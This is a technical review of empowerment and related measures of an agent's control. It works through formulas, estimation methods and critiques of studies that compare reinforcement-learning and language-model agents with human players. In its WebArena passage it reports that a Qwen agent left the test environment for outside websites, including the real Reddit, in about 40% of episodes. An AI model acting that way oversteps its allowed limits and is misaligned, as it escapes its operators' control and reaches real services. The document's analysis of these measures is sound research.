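Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the measure in *Empowerment* (2005). They drew on board games such as *Othello*, where the player with more available moves is usually better off. Counting moves is too crude in general, because two moves can have the same result and one move can have several possible results. They therefore treated acting as communication. The agent sends a message by choosing its actions, the environment serves as the channel, and the agent receives the message later through its sensors. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, the most information about the agent's choice of actions that can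 reach its sensors.

### The formula and a worked example

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Suppose an agent in state s takes an action A and ends up in state S′. The mutual information between them is the entropy of S′ minus the entropy that S′ still has once we know the action. Empowerment is its largest possible value over all the ways of choosing actions:

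$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(a)} I(A;S'\mid s)=\max_{p(a)}\big[H(S'\mid s)-H(S'\mid A,s)\big]$$

A can be a single action or a sequence of n actions, in which case S′ is the state n steps later. The first entropy is high if the agent can reach many different states, and the second is high if it can't predict where an action will lead.

The table applies the formula to an agent on a grid that can step up, down, left or right.

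| Situation | Entropy of outcomes | Entropy once the action is known | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four moves work | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Walls block two of the moves | 1.10 | 0 | 1.10 |
| Each move works 80% of the time | 1.39 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| The agent lands in a random neighbouring cell whatever it does | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

In the open grid, the four actions lead to four distinct cells, so empowerment is ln 4 = 1.39 nats. In the corner, two of the moves are blocked and both leave the agent where it is, so there are only three distinct outcomes and empowerment is ln 3 = 1.10 nats. To reach this value, the agent must make each open move a third of the time, so that all three outcomes are equally likely. If it chose among the four moves at random, it would stay in place half the time, and its mutual information would be only 1.04 nats. In the third row, a failed move takes the agent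 to one of the other three cells at random.

Empowerment rises with longer action sequences, but by less than the number of sequences suggests. Two steps in the open grid allow 16 sequences, which end in only 9 cells, so the empowerment is ln 9 = 2.20 nats instead of ln 16 = 2.77. As Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) note in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, empowerment in an environment without randomness is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach.

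As the last row of the table shows, an agent thrown around at random has zero empowerment, even though its state-visitation entropy is as high as that of an agent that moves at will. A television that changes channels at random also adds nothing to empowerment. However, a remote control that lets the agent pick any of 30 channels gives it ln 30 = 3.40 nats, more than twice as much as being able to walk in four directions. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove that an assistant trained to empower a person may therefore prefer an interface with many controls that affect nothing the person wants over one that lets them achieve every goal they might have.

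### What was possible and what happened

Suppose a particle is about to sweep through 8 cells, one per step, and the agent can tag it in any of them. The agent can choose where the particle ends up, so its empowerment over the final position is ln 8 = 2.08 nats. Once it tags the particle, its empowerment over that particle is zero, because nothing it does can move the particle again. Tagging also raises the lock count and starts to lower the entropy of the particle's visited positions, so the agent's control increases by those two measures even though its empowerment has fallen.

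An agent that maximises empowerment therefore has a reason to stay close to the particle without tagging it. This may partly explain why the empowerment agent in the 2021 experiment locked no particles in either version of TwoRoom, although its reward was based on what it would see, not on where the particles were.

Empowerment includes actions that the agent never takes, so an expert and a beginner who face the same monster with the same gun have the same empowerment. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* interprets empowerment as a property of the agent's body and surroundings, and the 2026 paper says explicitly that it isn't meant to score a particular controller. A researcher can still compare the two players by averaging the empowerment of the states each one reaches. The beginner would spend more time out of ammunition and so have fewer options.

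Ji and colleagues prove that a state's empowerment guarantees a minimum benefit from adapting to a task that the agent learns about later, provided that the environment has a finite number of states and the possible rewards favour no direction over another. The guarantee disappears when states are continuous. Suppose an agent can move a lever anywhere along one metre. If we distinguish positions a centimetre apart, it has about 100 outcomes and an empowerment of 4.61 nats. If we distinguish positions a tenth of a millimetre apart, it has about 10,000 outcomes and an empowerment of 9.21 nats. Without noise, empowerment grows without limit as we distinguish finer positions, even if no task depends on such tiny differences.

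The original formula also assumes that the agent fixes its whole sequence of actions in advance, which poorly describes aiming at a moving target. For example, a door might have one button and a random fault that determines, after the agent has made its plan, whether pressing the button opens or closes the door, with not pressing it doing the opposite. An agent that can't change its plan has no empowerment over the door. An agent that can see the fault and respond can leave the door open or closed, so it has ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of empowerment. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) credits Philippe Capdepuy with extending the definition in 2011 to agents that respond to what they observe.

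### Realised empowerment

Realised empowerment is the mutual information between the actions the agent actually takes and the states that follow. It leaves out the maximisation, so it depends on the agent's behaviour. Ji and colleagues also trace the distinction to Capdepuy, and call the maximised quantity potential empowerment and the realised one effective empowerment. Belikov calls the realised one on-policy empowerment. *Active Inference* (2026) gives the example of a footballer with the ball, whose empowerment is high because they could send it almost anywhere. In front of an open goal, a footballer who wants to score will only shoot, so their realised empowerment is lower.

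Realised empowerment can't exceed the entropy of the agent's own actions, because an observer can't learn more about an action than was uncertain beforehand. An agent that always takes the one best action in a given state therefore has a realised empowerment of zero over single actions. In an open grid, a random agent has the maximum of 1.39 nats, while an agent that takes one move 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time has 0.94 nats. Realised empowerment can therefore fall as an agent gets better at a task, because its actions become more predictable.

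This makes the choice of tasks crucial in any evaluation that uses the realised form. Suppose the researcher picks one of the four neighbouring cells at random as the goal, tells the agent which one it is, and gives it one step to get there. The next table compares four agents over many trials. The third column shows the mutual information between the agent's goal and the states that follow, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal revelation.

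| Agent | Realised empowerment | Goal revelation | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always moves left | 0 | 0 | 25% |
| Moves at random | 1.39 | 0 | 25% |
| Moves to the goal | 1.39 | 1.39 | 100% |
| Aims for the goal, but every control is reversed | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0% |

All four have an empowerment of 1.39 nats. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that goal revelation can never exceed realised empowerment, which can never exceed empowerment. But the agent with reversed controls shows that even goal revelation can be at its maximum when an agent achieves none of its goals. In their simulations of random one-step environments, empowerment, goal revelation and a measure of how well an agent could reach its goals were correlated, but agreed on the best state only about half the time.

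The successful agent in the third row gets a high score only because its goal varies and the calculation leaves the goal out of the state. With one fixed goal, or with the goal included in the state, it would always make the same move in the same state and score zero. A researcher therefore has to vary the goals, say whether the state includes them, and report the score of a random agent. Otherwise, readers could mistake more random actions for more control.

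### Estimating the capacity

In a small environment, a researcher can estimate the probability of each outcome by trying every action many times and counting what follows. They still have to find the best way of choosing actions, and the standard method for this is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm:

1. Start with every action equally likely.
2. Work out how often each outcome would occur overall.
3. For each action, calculate the KL divergence of its outcomes from the overall distribution. Multiply the action's probability by e to the power of that divergence, then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1.
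4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mutual information stops rising.

In the corner example, each open move leads to an outcome that initially occurs a quarter of the time, so the move's probability is multiplied by 4. The blocked moves both lead to an outcome that initially occurs half the time, so their probabilities are multiplied by 2. After rescaling, the open moves each have probability 1/3 and the blocked moves each have probability 1/6, which is already the best choice.

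Counting underestimates visitation entropy on average, but it overestimates mutual information, because chance differences between actions look like effects. Suppose the agent lands in one of four cells at random whatever it does, and the researcher tries each action 10 times. With equally likely actions, the estimate will average about 0.11 nats, although the true value is zero. The maximisation then raises the estimate further by favouring the actions whose outcomes happened to differ most.

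The number of action sequences is a bigger obstacle. TwoRoom has six actions, so there are about 60 million ten-action sequences, and each would need several trials.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, avoid counting by learning a simpler description of the environment. Neural networks convert observations, which can be images, and sequences of actions into short lists of numbers. The method trains these networks so that the final list is approximately a matrix times the list for the actions, plus Gaussian noise. The matrix depends on the starting state. For a channel of this kind, the capacity has a known form:

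$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p_1,p_2,\ldots}\ \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln(1+\sigma_i p_i)$$

Each σᵢ describes how strongly actions can push the outcome in one direction compared with the noise. The pᵢ are the shares of a fixed total effort assigned to each direction, and a simple search finds the best division. If there is only one direction and σp = 3, the empowerment is ½ ln 4 = 0.69 nats, the same as if the agent could choose between two outcomes and reliably produce either one.

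Zhao and colleagues tested the estimate by training agents to seek high empowerment. A ball in a box has the most options in the middle, away from the walls, and their method and two earlier ones all learned to move it there. A pendulum has the most options when it is balanced upright, since gravity then helps it reach other positions. Only their method consistently learned to balance it. The method also balanced a pendulum using images alone. These tests show that the estimate is highest in the right place, which is enough for training. They don't establish that its values in nats are correct, and those values also depend on the budget and on how well the learned description fits.

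The method did worse in larger environments. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin et al., 2026) used it as a baseline with a simulated four-legged robot. In a walled arena, the robot hardly moved. When the researchers measured empowerment only over a ball's position, the robot sometimes reached the ball but kicked it into a corner, where the robot could do less with it.

One method replaces sequences of actions with skills, which are learned policies that can respond to what happens. One network carries out a randomly chosen skill, and another predicts the skill from the state it led to. If there are 8 equally likely skills and the second network gives the right one a probability of 50%, the state provides ln(0.5 ÷ 0.125) = 1.39 nats of information about the skill. Imperfect skills or predictions make the average too low, so it is a lower bound on empowerment. A separate policy then learns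 to reach states where the estimate is high.

This policy took the robot to the ball, and the skills then kicked the ball in different directions. In Craftax-Classic, the agent unlocked seven or eight of the 22 achievements per episode after a billion steps, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agent without a task reward. It also made tools and, early in training, built shelters out of plants and crafting tables. But Ji and colleagues measured its empowerment only over the inventory, so that it wouldn't seek control over its hunger or health. Twelve of the achievements put an item in the inventory, so the achievement count is less independent of the training signal than it looks.

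### EELMA: estimating realised empowerment from text

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use realised empowerment to evaluate agents, including ones that browse websites and use software tools. Their method, EELMA, needs only recordings of what the agent read and did. For a state s, an action a and a state s* some random number of steps later, they define the quantity as

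$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(s_*\mid s,a)}{P(s_*\mid s)}\right]$$

If knowing the action makes the resulting state four times as likely as it would be without that knowledge, that case contributes ln 4 = 1.39 nats. Song and colleagues report their results in bits, so the figures below are also in bits.

Counting fails with text because the same state can have many descriptions. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" would count as two states. EELMA therefore uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, and trains networks to recognise which future belongs to which present. For each example, the networks compare the text that really followed with texts from other recordings, and learn to give the real one a higher score. This is called contrastive learning. One score uses the current text o and the action, and the other uses only the current text.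 The estimate is the average difference between them:

$$\hat{\mathcal{E}}=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(o,a)^\top\psi(o_*)-\phi(o)^\top\psi(o_*)\big]$$

Here φ and ψ are the vectors that the networks produce for the present and the future. After ideal training, each score measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely the future text is given the present than in general. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out how common the text is and leaves the effect of the action.

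In practice, each score also contains an error that depends on the present text, or on the text and the action. Song and colleagues warn that these errors may not cancel when the number of comparison texts is finite or training is imperfect. The contrastive objective for each score gives a lower bound on mutual information, but subtracting one lower bound from another doesn't give a lower bound, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Some published values are negative, which is impossible for true mutual information.

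Song and colleagues checked EELMA against known answers in Gridworld, where an agent moves among boxes on a 5-by-5 grid, and in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves disks between rods. The version with four disks and three rods has 81 arrangements, few enough to estimate realised empowerment by counting. EELMA's estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the counted values. In Gridworld, estimates were lowest when immovable boxes fenced the agent in, higher when there was a way out, and highest when the agent could push the boxes.

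The high rank correlation is good evidence that EELMA puts states in roughly the right order, but the values themselves can still be wrong. In the Tower of Hanoi, the average was 0.223 bits with EELMA and 0.295 bits with counting. Both methods measure realised empowerment, so comparing them can't show whether realised empowerment is a good measure of ability.

The results for reworded descriptions are less clear. In Gridworld, EELMA's average was 0.155 bits with rewording and 0.149 without, while the average from counting fell from 0.134 to 0.011. For the Tower of Hanoi, the main results give EELMA a typical error of 0.127 bits with rewording, but an appendix reports that its average dropped to 0.025 bits and calls this a substantial degradation. That average is 0.27 bits too low, which is hard to reconcile with a typical error about half that size.

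When Song and colleagues made the games harder by adding boxes or disks, realised empowerment fell relative to the maximum computed with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, and the agents' rewards also fell. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step before acting, realised empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in Gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. Goals varied at random in both games, so a capable agent had a reason to act differently in different episodes.

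**Browsing the web.** WebArena is a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on websites modelled on real ones. Song and colleagues tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on it: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B. They report rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.94 between realised empowerment and reward on three of the four sites. These can't be correlations between the four models' averages, because a rank correlation between two sets of four values without ties is always a multiple of 0.2. In the published averages, GPT-4o is ahead on both measures on all three sites, but the order of o3 and GPT-4o-mini differs between the measures on two of them. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

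On the fourth site, an online shop, there was no clear relationship. Song and colleagues suggest that the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than getting to the right page. The measure failed in a different way for Qwen, which left the test environment for outside websites, including the real Reddit, in about 40% of its episodes on the copy of Reddit. As a result, it saw a wide variety of pages and had fairly high realised empowerment, but it completed few tasks.

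EELMA also identified individual actions that opened up new options. In one version of the tests, the agent had to find a password and log in before it could do anything else, which GPT-4o managed in 137 of 182 episodes. Typing a valid password scored 0.154 bits on average, while typing an invalid one scored −0.112. Logging in earned no reward, so a monitor based on this score could flag such a step without anyone listing it beforehand.

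In τ-bench, agents handle customer service requests by calling software tools. Song and colleagues compared three sizes of Qwen2.5 on it. On airline tasks, realised empowerment rose with model size, from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74 bits, and so did reward. Three models would fall into a given order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence. On retail tasks, where the models passed only 3–7% of the time, empowerment fell with size. The smaller models invented invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted these as outcomes the models controlled.

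Over both sets of tasks, the rank correlation with reward was 0.71 for realised empowerment and −0.71 for visitation entropy, because the better models made fewer distinct tool calls. Each correlation was calculated from only six points, and the models did much better on airline tasks than on retail ones. A positive correlation over all six may therefore reflect the difference between the two kinds of task more than differences between models.

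### What agents learn to ignore

An agent that seeks empowerment can ignore things that don't affect what it can do. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) studies how this affects the agent's representation of the world. The paper examines the network that identifies skills from their results, which needs one representation of the starting state and another of the final state.

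The representation of the starting state groups together states with the same possible futures, so two places in a maze that differ only in the colour of the walls have the same representation. The representation of the final state groups together states that the agent reaches in the same ways. Suppose a door turns out to be locked half of the time. Being in front of the locked door and being in front of the open one have the same final-state representation, because the same actions lead to both, but different starting-state representations, because the agent can go through only the open door. When Bastankhah and colleagues forced the two representations to be alike in a small example, the empowerment of one state fell from 0.69 to 0.

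If the representations and policies carry no unnecessary information, both representations provably leave out anything that the agent can't influence and that doesn't influence what it can do. The representation of final states also keeps everything relevant to control if the relevant part of the environment has no randomness and any two of its states can be reached from a common starting point in the same number of steps.

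In experiments, the researchers added random numbers to the observations of a maze and a four-legged robot, and patches of random pixels to images of a kitchen. The learned representation changed at least 1,000 times more in response to the real parts of the observation than to the noise. Agents later trained on a task with this representation did substantially better than agents that used the noisy observations directly.

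A particle that an agent can neither tag nor bump into would count as noise of this kind, so it would be correct to drop it from the representation. Dropping a particle that the agent could tag but hasn't found yet would be a mistake. The theory doesn't cover that case because it assumes the agent sees the full state.

### Observations or states?

Rhinehart and colleagues say that empowerment concerns the agent's observations, while the entropy in their own approach concerns the underlying state. This is accurate for the original definition of empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues chose sensor readings because they wanted a measure that doesn't need a "god's eye view" of the world. They point out that a neurosurgeon might see that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive any result, you will never know you have this control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction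 also titled *Empowerment*, likewise say the measure covers both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control.

This distinction between observations and states doesn't hold for empowerment in general. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2019) writes the formula in terms of the environment's state, and Song and colleagues define their version over latent states, meaning the true state behind the text. The definition of channel capacity doesn't require S′ to be an observation. Entropy doesn't have to be computed from the state either, since SMiRL and several other methods compute it from images.

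Empowerment can differ greatly depending on whether it is computed over observations or over the true state. Suppose an agent stands in a room with four walls of different colours and can turn to face any of them. Its empowerment over its next observation is ln 4 = 1.39 nats, although turning affects nothing in the room. If it also has a switch for a lamp in another room that it can't see, the switch adds ln 2 = 0.69 nats to its empowerment over the true state but nothing to its empowerment over observations. An agent in DefendTheCenter can similarly change what it sees by turning, without affecting any monsters.

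Defining empowerment over states doesn't by itself solve this problem, because someone still has to measure the states. EELMA uses text as a substitute, which is reasonable in the two games because the text gives the position of every box or disk. In WebArena, the agent sees one page at a time, so moving to another page changes the text even if nothing on the site has changed. The error messages in τ-bench are similar. Song and colleagues define empowerment over the true state, but in WebArena and τ-bench their estimate is much closer to the measure of observations that Rhinehart and colleagues describe.

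In a simulator, a researcher can use the true positions of the monsters or boxes as S′, as Rhinehart and colleagues did for visitation entropy. Turning to face another wall would then not count towards empowerment, and the unseen lamp would count only if the researcher had included it in S′.

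## Whether the measures agree with one another and with human play

Two measures that both capture control should rank agents in roughly the same order. In the small version of TwoRoom, ranking the nine agents of the 2021 experiment by particles locked gives almost the same order as ranking them from lowest to highest entropy, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 means identical orders and 0 means no relation). In the large version the correlation is only 0.52, because agents that locked some of the particles ended up with higher entropy than agents that locked none. Even in the small version, the correlation between particles locked and visibility is only 0.56.

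Two measures can also agree because they share a flaw, so researchers have looked for an outside standard, and one candidate is human play.

### Seven agents in four games

Matusch and colleagues used the Atari games *Breakout*, *Seaquest* and *Montezuma's Revenge* and the wood-collecting version of Minecraft. Seven agents played each Atari game for 100 million frames. One trained on the game's score, two on curiosity alone (ICM and RND), and two on curiosity plus the score; one pressed random buttons, and one did nothing. All but the two ICM agents also played Minecraft, for 12 million frames each. In total, the study covered 26 pairs of agent and game and 2.1 billion steps.

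They calculated three quantities for each pair from the images, shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Input entropy is the entropy of the images, and higher values count as better here, unlike in TwoRoom. Information gain is how much the agent's experience reveals about which image follows which action. Empowerment is the realised kind, over a single step. They compared all three with the game's score and with human similarity, which is the number of different images that both the agent and human players saw, divided by the number that either saw.

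| Game | Entropy and score | Information gain and score | Empowerment and score | Entropy and humans | Information gain and humans | Empowerment and humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout* | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| *Seaquest* | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Minecraft | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
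| All four | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The score correlates with human similarity at 0.67, less strongly than entropy or information gain. Matusch and colleagues conclude that entropy and information gain may be better guides than typical task rewards for building agents that behave like people.

The correlations with the score vary a lot by game. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, four of the seven agents scored almost nothing, so there is little variation in score for any measure to correlate with. Each game's correlations are based on only five or seven agents, and Matusch and colleagues present them as exploratory.

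### The agent that does nothing

The inactive agent scores lowest, or ties for lowest, on every scale in every game. A single point like that can create a correlation. If six agents score around 10 on two uncorrelated scales, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, adding a seventh agent that scores zero on both raises the correlation from zero to 0.93.

Matusch and colleagues published the values for every agent, so we can repeat their calculation without the inactive agent. Their figures for all four games equal the average of the correlations for each game, weighted by the number of agents. We calculated the last column below in the same way.

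| Pair of measures | All 26 pairs | Without the inactive agent |
|---|---|---|
| Score and human similarity | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Entropy and human similarity | 0.89 | 0.29 |
| Information gain and human similarity | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| Empowerment and human similarity | 0.66 | −0.16 |
| Entropy and information gain | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Entropy and empowerment | 0.66 | −0.33 |

Among agents that do something, the main result reverses, and the game's score correlates with human similarity more strongly than any of the three intrinsic quantities. Their correlations with the score also fall, to 0.13 for entropy and about zero for the other two.

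The Minecraft part of this is rough because the published human similarities have only one significant figure. In the Atari games alone, the correlation with human similarity is 0.57 for the score, 0.49 for both entropy and information gain, and −0.29 for empowerment. With so few agents, the gap between 0.57 and 0.49 is not meaningful, but the Atari data do not show the claimed advantage over the score. The correlation for entropy also varies widely by game, from 0.80 in *Breakout* and 0.62 in *Seaquest* to 0.05 in *Montezuma's Revenge*.

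The inactive agent has a place in the comparison because a measure of control ought to rank it last. But this is a very easy test, which even a count of button presses would pass.

Entropy and information gain agree closely even without the inactive agent. Empowerment agrees less with either of them. In *Breakout*, the random agent has the most empowerment, because nearly every button moves the paddle and the agent's choices are as varied as possible. In *Seaquest*, the agent trained only on the score has the most, but its images overlap less with those of human players than any other agent's except the inactive one's.

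### Overlap with human players

Human similarity also depends, by definition, on how many different images an agent sees. Suppose human players saw 100 different images. An agent that saw 10 of those and no others has a similarity of 10%. If it saw 100 images, 50 of them shared with the humans, its similarity is 50 out of 150, or 33%. An agent therefore has to see many images to reach a high similarity, which usually raises its entropy too. But similarity falls again if the agent sees many images that the humans didn't. An agent that saw 1,000 images, including all 100 of the human ones, has a similarity of 10%.

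Matusch and colleagues also tried a version of human similarity based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. The correlation with entropy fell from 0.89 to 0.77, and the correlation with the score from 0.67 to 0.26. The two versions have a correlation of only 0.78 with each other, so how closely an agent appears to play like a person depends on the formula. Nobody recorded what instructions the human players received, and a person told to score points will visit different places from one told to look around.

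The *Breakout* values are also doubtful. The ICM agent trained only on curiosity has an entropy of 16.2 nats in this game, which requires at least e^16.2, or about 11 million, different images. The human recordings contain about 250,000 frames, so the overlap can't be more than about 2.2%. The published figure is 3.46%, exactly the same as for two other agents. This matters because *Breakout* has the highest of the remaining correlations between entropy and human similarity.

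The formula for information gain also had a large effect. Information gain's correlation with human similarity was −0.36 when Matusch and colleagues counted every repetition of a transition, and 0.79 when they counted each distinct transition once. They chose the second formula partly because these games are nearly deterministic, so an agent learns little from seeing the same thing twice. But they also chose it because it worked better in practice, so the 0.79 is weaker evidence than it would be if they had fixed the formula in advance.

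### Children and adults in Crafter

Lidayan and colleagues analysed how 26 children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults explored a slightly simplified version of Crafter for up to 20 minutes. A short video explained the buttons, but nobody told the players what to aim for, and the screen showed no score. For comparison, the researchers trained agents for a million steps on one of three rewards, with 13 agents per reward, and added a random agent. NovelD rewards crossing from familiar to unfamiliar territory, APT estimates state entropy from distances between neighbours, and the third reward is for achievements and health.

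A state in their calculations consists of the object in front of the player, the contents of the inventory and any gain in health, food, water or energy. They left out steps in which the player only moved.

Players with higher entropy and empowerment had higher achievement scores, among both children and adults. Information gain had no such relation. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a player can gain a lot of information by trying every button in every state, even though most buttons do nothing. Adults had higher entropy and empowerment than children and all of the agents. APT had the lowest entropy of the trained agents, although it was trained to raise entropy. It had raised entropy in its own learned representation, which evidently differs a good deal from the states the researchers used.

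Entropy rose quickly, then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues take this as a hint that rewards based on entropy may guide exploration better early on, and rewards based on empowerment may do so later.

A simpler possible explanation is that total empowerment can grow just because a player has visited more states, since it is the sum of the empowerment calculated for each state. The table shows a player who divides their time evenly among a growing number of states and has 0.5 nats of empowerment in each.

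| States visited | Entropy | Summed empowerment | Average empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 5.30 | 100 | 0.5 |

Entropy levels off because it grows with the logarithm of the number of states, while summed empowerment keeps climbing because it grows in proportion to that number, even though the player's control in each state never changes. This would also make empowerment rise more steeply among players with high entropy, as Lidayan and colleagues found. Reporting average empowerment per state alongside the sum would show how much of the increase comes from better control.

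Trying more actions in more places also raises the total, whether or not the player can repeat the results. The estimate for each state treats the outcome of an untried action as completely uncertain. A player who tries two actions once each and sees two different results gets at least ln 2 = 0.69 nats for that state, even if chance produced the difference.

The relation with achievements also comes partly from how the measures are defined. Collecting wood, for example, counts as an achievement and also creates a new state because it changes the inventory. Playing time could be another common cause, because some children stopped early, and a longer session gives a player more chances to collect achievements, states and tested actions. Information gain is averaged per step and falls as the game becomes familiar, so a longer session doesn't raise it in the same way. This may help explain why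 it didn't track achievements.

Lidayan and colleagues warn that their results are sensitive to the choice of state representation and that the sample is small. Experience with Minecraft also matters, and 77% of the children and 54% of the adults had played it before.

### Agents trained on the measures

In both studies, nearly all of the players were pursuing something other than the quantity the researchers calculated, so a correlation among them doesn't show what an agent would do if trained on it. *From Curiosity to Competence* tested this in a grid world with deadly lava and slippery ice. The agent starts in a corner, behind a narrow passage between walls and lava.

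A simple agent trained on information gain discovered the most states in 10,000 steps but often died, because it kept trying to learn where the ice would send it and slid into the lava. The agent trained on empowerment stayed where it started, so it never died but discovered almost nothing. Adding the two rewards together gave the best ratio of discoveries to deaths. A more complex agent, which learned a world model from images, explored the whole starting room when trained on empowerment but still didn't get through the passage.

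This seems to contradict the Crafter result, in which empowerment was associated with successful exploration. Much of the difference comes from how the two measures sum empowerment. The grid-world agent receives the empowerment of its current state at every step, so standing for 10,000 steps in a state with 1 nat of empowerment scores 10,000 nats. The Crafter formula counts each state only once, so the same behaviour scores 1 nat, and the agent must reach new states to score more.

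The best reward also depended on the environment. When the agents later had to reach goals in new grids, those trained on novelty or information gain did best where events were predictable, and those trained on empowerment did better where events were random. Although high entropy went with a high score in *Breakout*, the information-gain agent in one random but harmless environment had a high entropy of observations and hardly ever visited the goal, because it kept watching walls that moved at random.

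Keller and colleagues found similar reversals in their much larger comparison from November 2026. In simulated control tasks where the agent senses its own joints, many of the 24 objectives prepared it as well as training on the task itself. In Craftax, the best objective reached only 51% of the performance achieved by training on the task, and many of the entropy and competency objectives that had beaten random exploration in the control tasks didn't help. (Empowerment belongs to the competency group.) Two methods that estimate the same quantity can also perform differently. Proto-RL and a variant of APT both reward distance from neighbouring states, but over nine tests Proto-RL produced an average gain of 25.8% and the APT variant a loss of 1.7%. They differ in how they represent states and which ones they sample, so a poor result for one estimator is weak evidence about entropy in general.

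### How much a match can establish

Correlations across agents can help researchers choose measures of control. A researcher can drop a measure that doesn't separate skilled players from inactive ones. If two measures agree as closely as entropy and information gain did, it may be enough to report one of them for agents and games of that kind. But a good match with human or animal behaviour could have many explanations.

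In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 20 intrinsic objectives in a simulated fruit fly body. They then let each agent walk on a virtual ball, as nine real flies had done on a real one. Some agents matched the flies' average preference for turning left or right, but untrained networks with random settings did too, so matching the average gives no evidence about the objective. Nine of the 20 objectives produced no turns, or turns in only one direction.

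The researchers then added harder tests, which measured how much the flies differed from one another and how well brain activity predicted the direction of a turn 8 to 15 seconds ahead. In the flies, predictions from brain activity were right 66.5% of the time and predictions from earlier movement 60.5%, where guessing would give 50%. DIAYN, which trains a set of distinct skills, was the best objective overall. Its accuracies were 82.1% and 74.7%, so it matches the ratio between the two kinds of prediction very well, but its turns are much easier to predict than a fly's. It also reproduced much of the variety among flies, while an untrained network with the same schedule of skills did not. These results are much stronger evidence than a match on averages, though other, untried objectives might fit equally well.

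Even a strong correlation doesn't rule out a bad result when an agent is trained to maximise the measure. Viteri and colleagues show this for empowerment with an alarm machine that the agent can either inspect or play with. Playing lets the agent choose the digit on the display, which gives it one bit of empowerment at each display step, while inspecting leaves the display off. Every policy that maximises average empowerment therefore skips the inspection, although inspecting is more informative. Across a mixed group of agents, those with more empowerment might still have learned more, but an agent trained to maximise empowerment would not fit that pattern.

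The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Among ten of the children in the Crafter study, those who more often stated goals aloud unlocked more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.8. Saying "I need meat!" may help a child concentrate, but it is just as possible that a child who already understands the game has more goals to talk about. Asking a random half of the children to say their goals aloud would help show which explanation is right.

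### Intervening on the agent's actions

Control means that an agent's actions cause changes in its environment, so the most direct test is to change what the agent does and measure again. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) describes a causal relation as one in which intervening on the cause changes the effect, and says these are the relations an agent seeking empowerment would look for.

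Suppose dark clouds appear on half of all days, it rains on exactly those days, and an agent opens an umbrella whenever it sees the clouds. If the researcher's description of the state leaves out the clouds, the recordings show a perfect relation between the umbrella and the rain, with mutual information of ln 2 = 0.69 nats. If a coin flip instead determines when the umbrella opens, the mutual information drops to zero, because the umbrella does not influence the weather.

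*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) found the same kind of confusion in simulated robots whose observations included distracting variables. One method learned to predict the next state from ordinary recordings, then selected the variables that seemed most sensitive to the agent's actions. About half of the variables it selected were distractors that only varied along with things the agent affected. On a task where an arm has to reach a target, an agent using those variables earned an average return of 5, compared with 929 when the variables were selected by intervening on the actions.

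For a measure such as the capture rate, a researcher can run the test in three steps:

1. Let the trained agent play from a set of starting positions, and record the result.
2. Repeat the episodes from the same positions, with the same random numbers for the environment, but replace every action with doing nothing.
3. Repeat them again with the actions the agent chose in some other episode.

The third step keeps the agent's habits, such as how often it presses each button, but removes its response to what is happening. If the box is captured 70% of the time in the first step, 20% in the second and 50% in the third, then acting adds 50 percentage points. Of these, 20 come from responding to the box and 30 from the agent's habits.

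The inactive agent in the Atari study provides a crude version of the second step. In *Seaquest*, where enemies appear by themselves, the images have an entropy of 6.7 nats for the inactive agent, 12.4 for an agent that presses random buttons and 17.0 for RND without the score. In Minecraft the figures are 9.4, 16.2 and 14.8, so pressing buttons without any skill could account for nearly all of the entropy above the inactive level.

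The result also depends on when the researcher disables the agent's actions. If an agent has frozen every particle in TwoRoom by step 50, disabling its actions then changes nothing for the rest of the episode, but this doesn't mean the agent had no control. In DefendTheCenter, the monsters would come back after the actions were disabled. Disabling the actions at the start measures everything the agent achieves, while disabling them later measures how much continuing effort the result requires.

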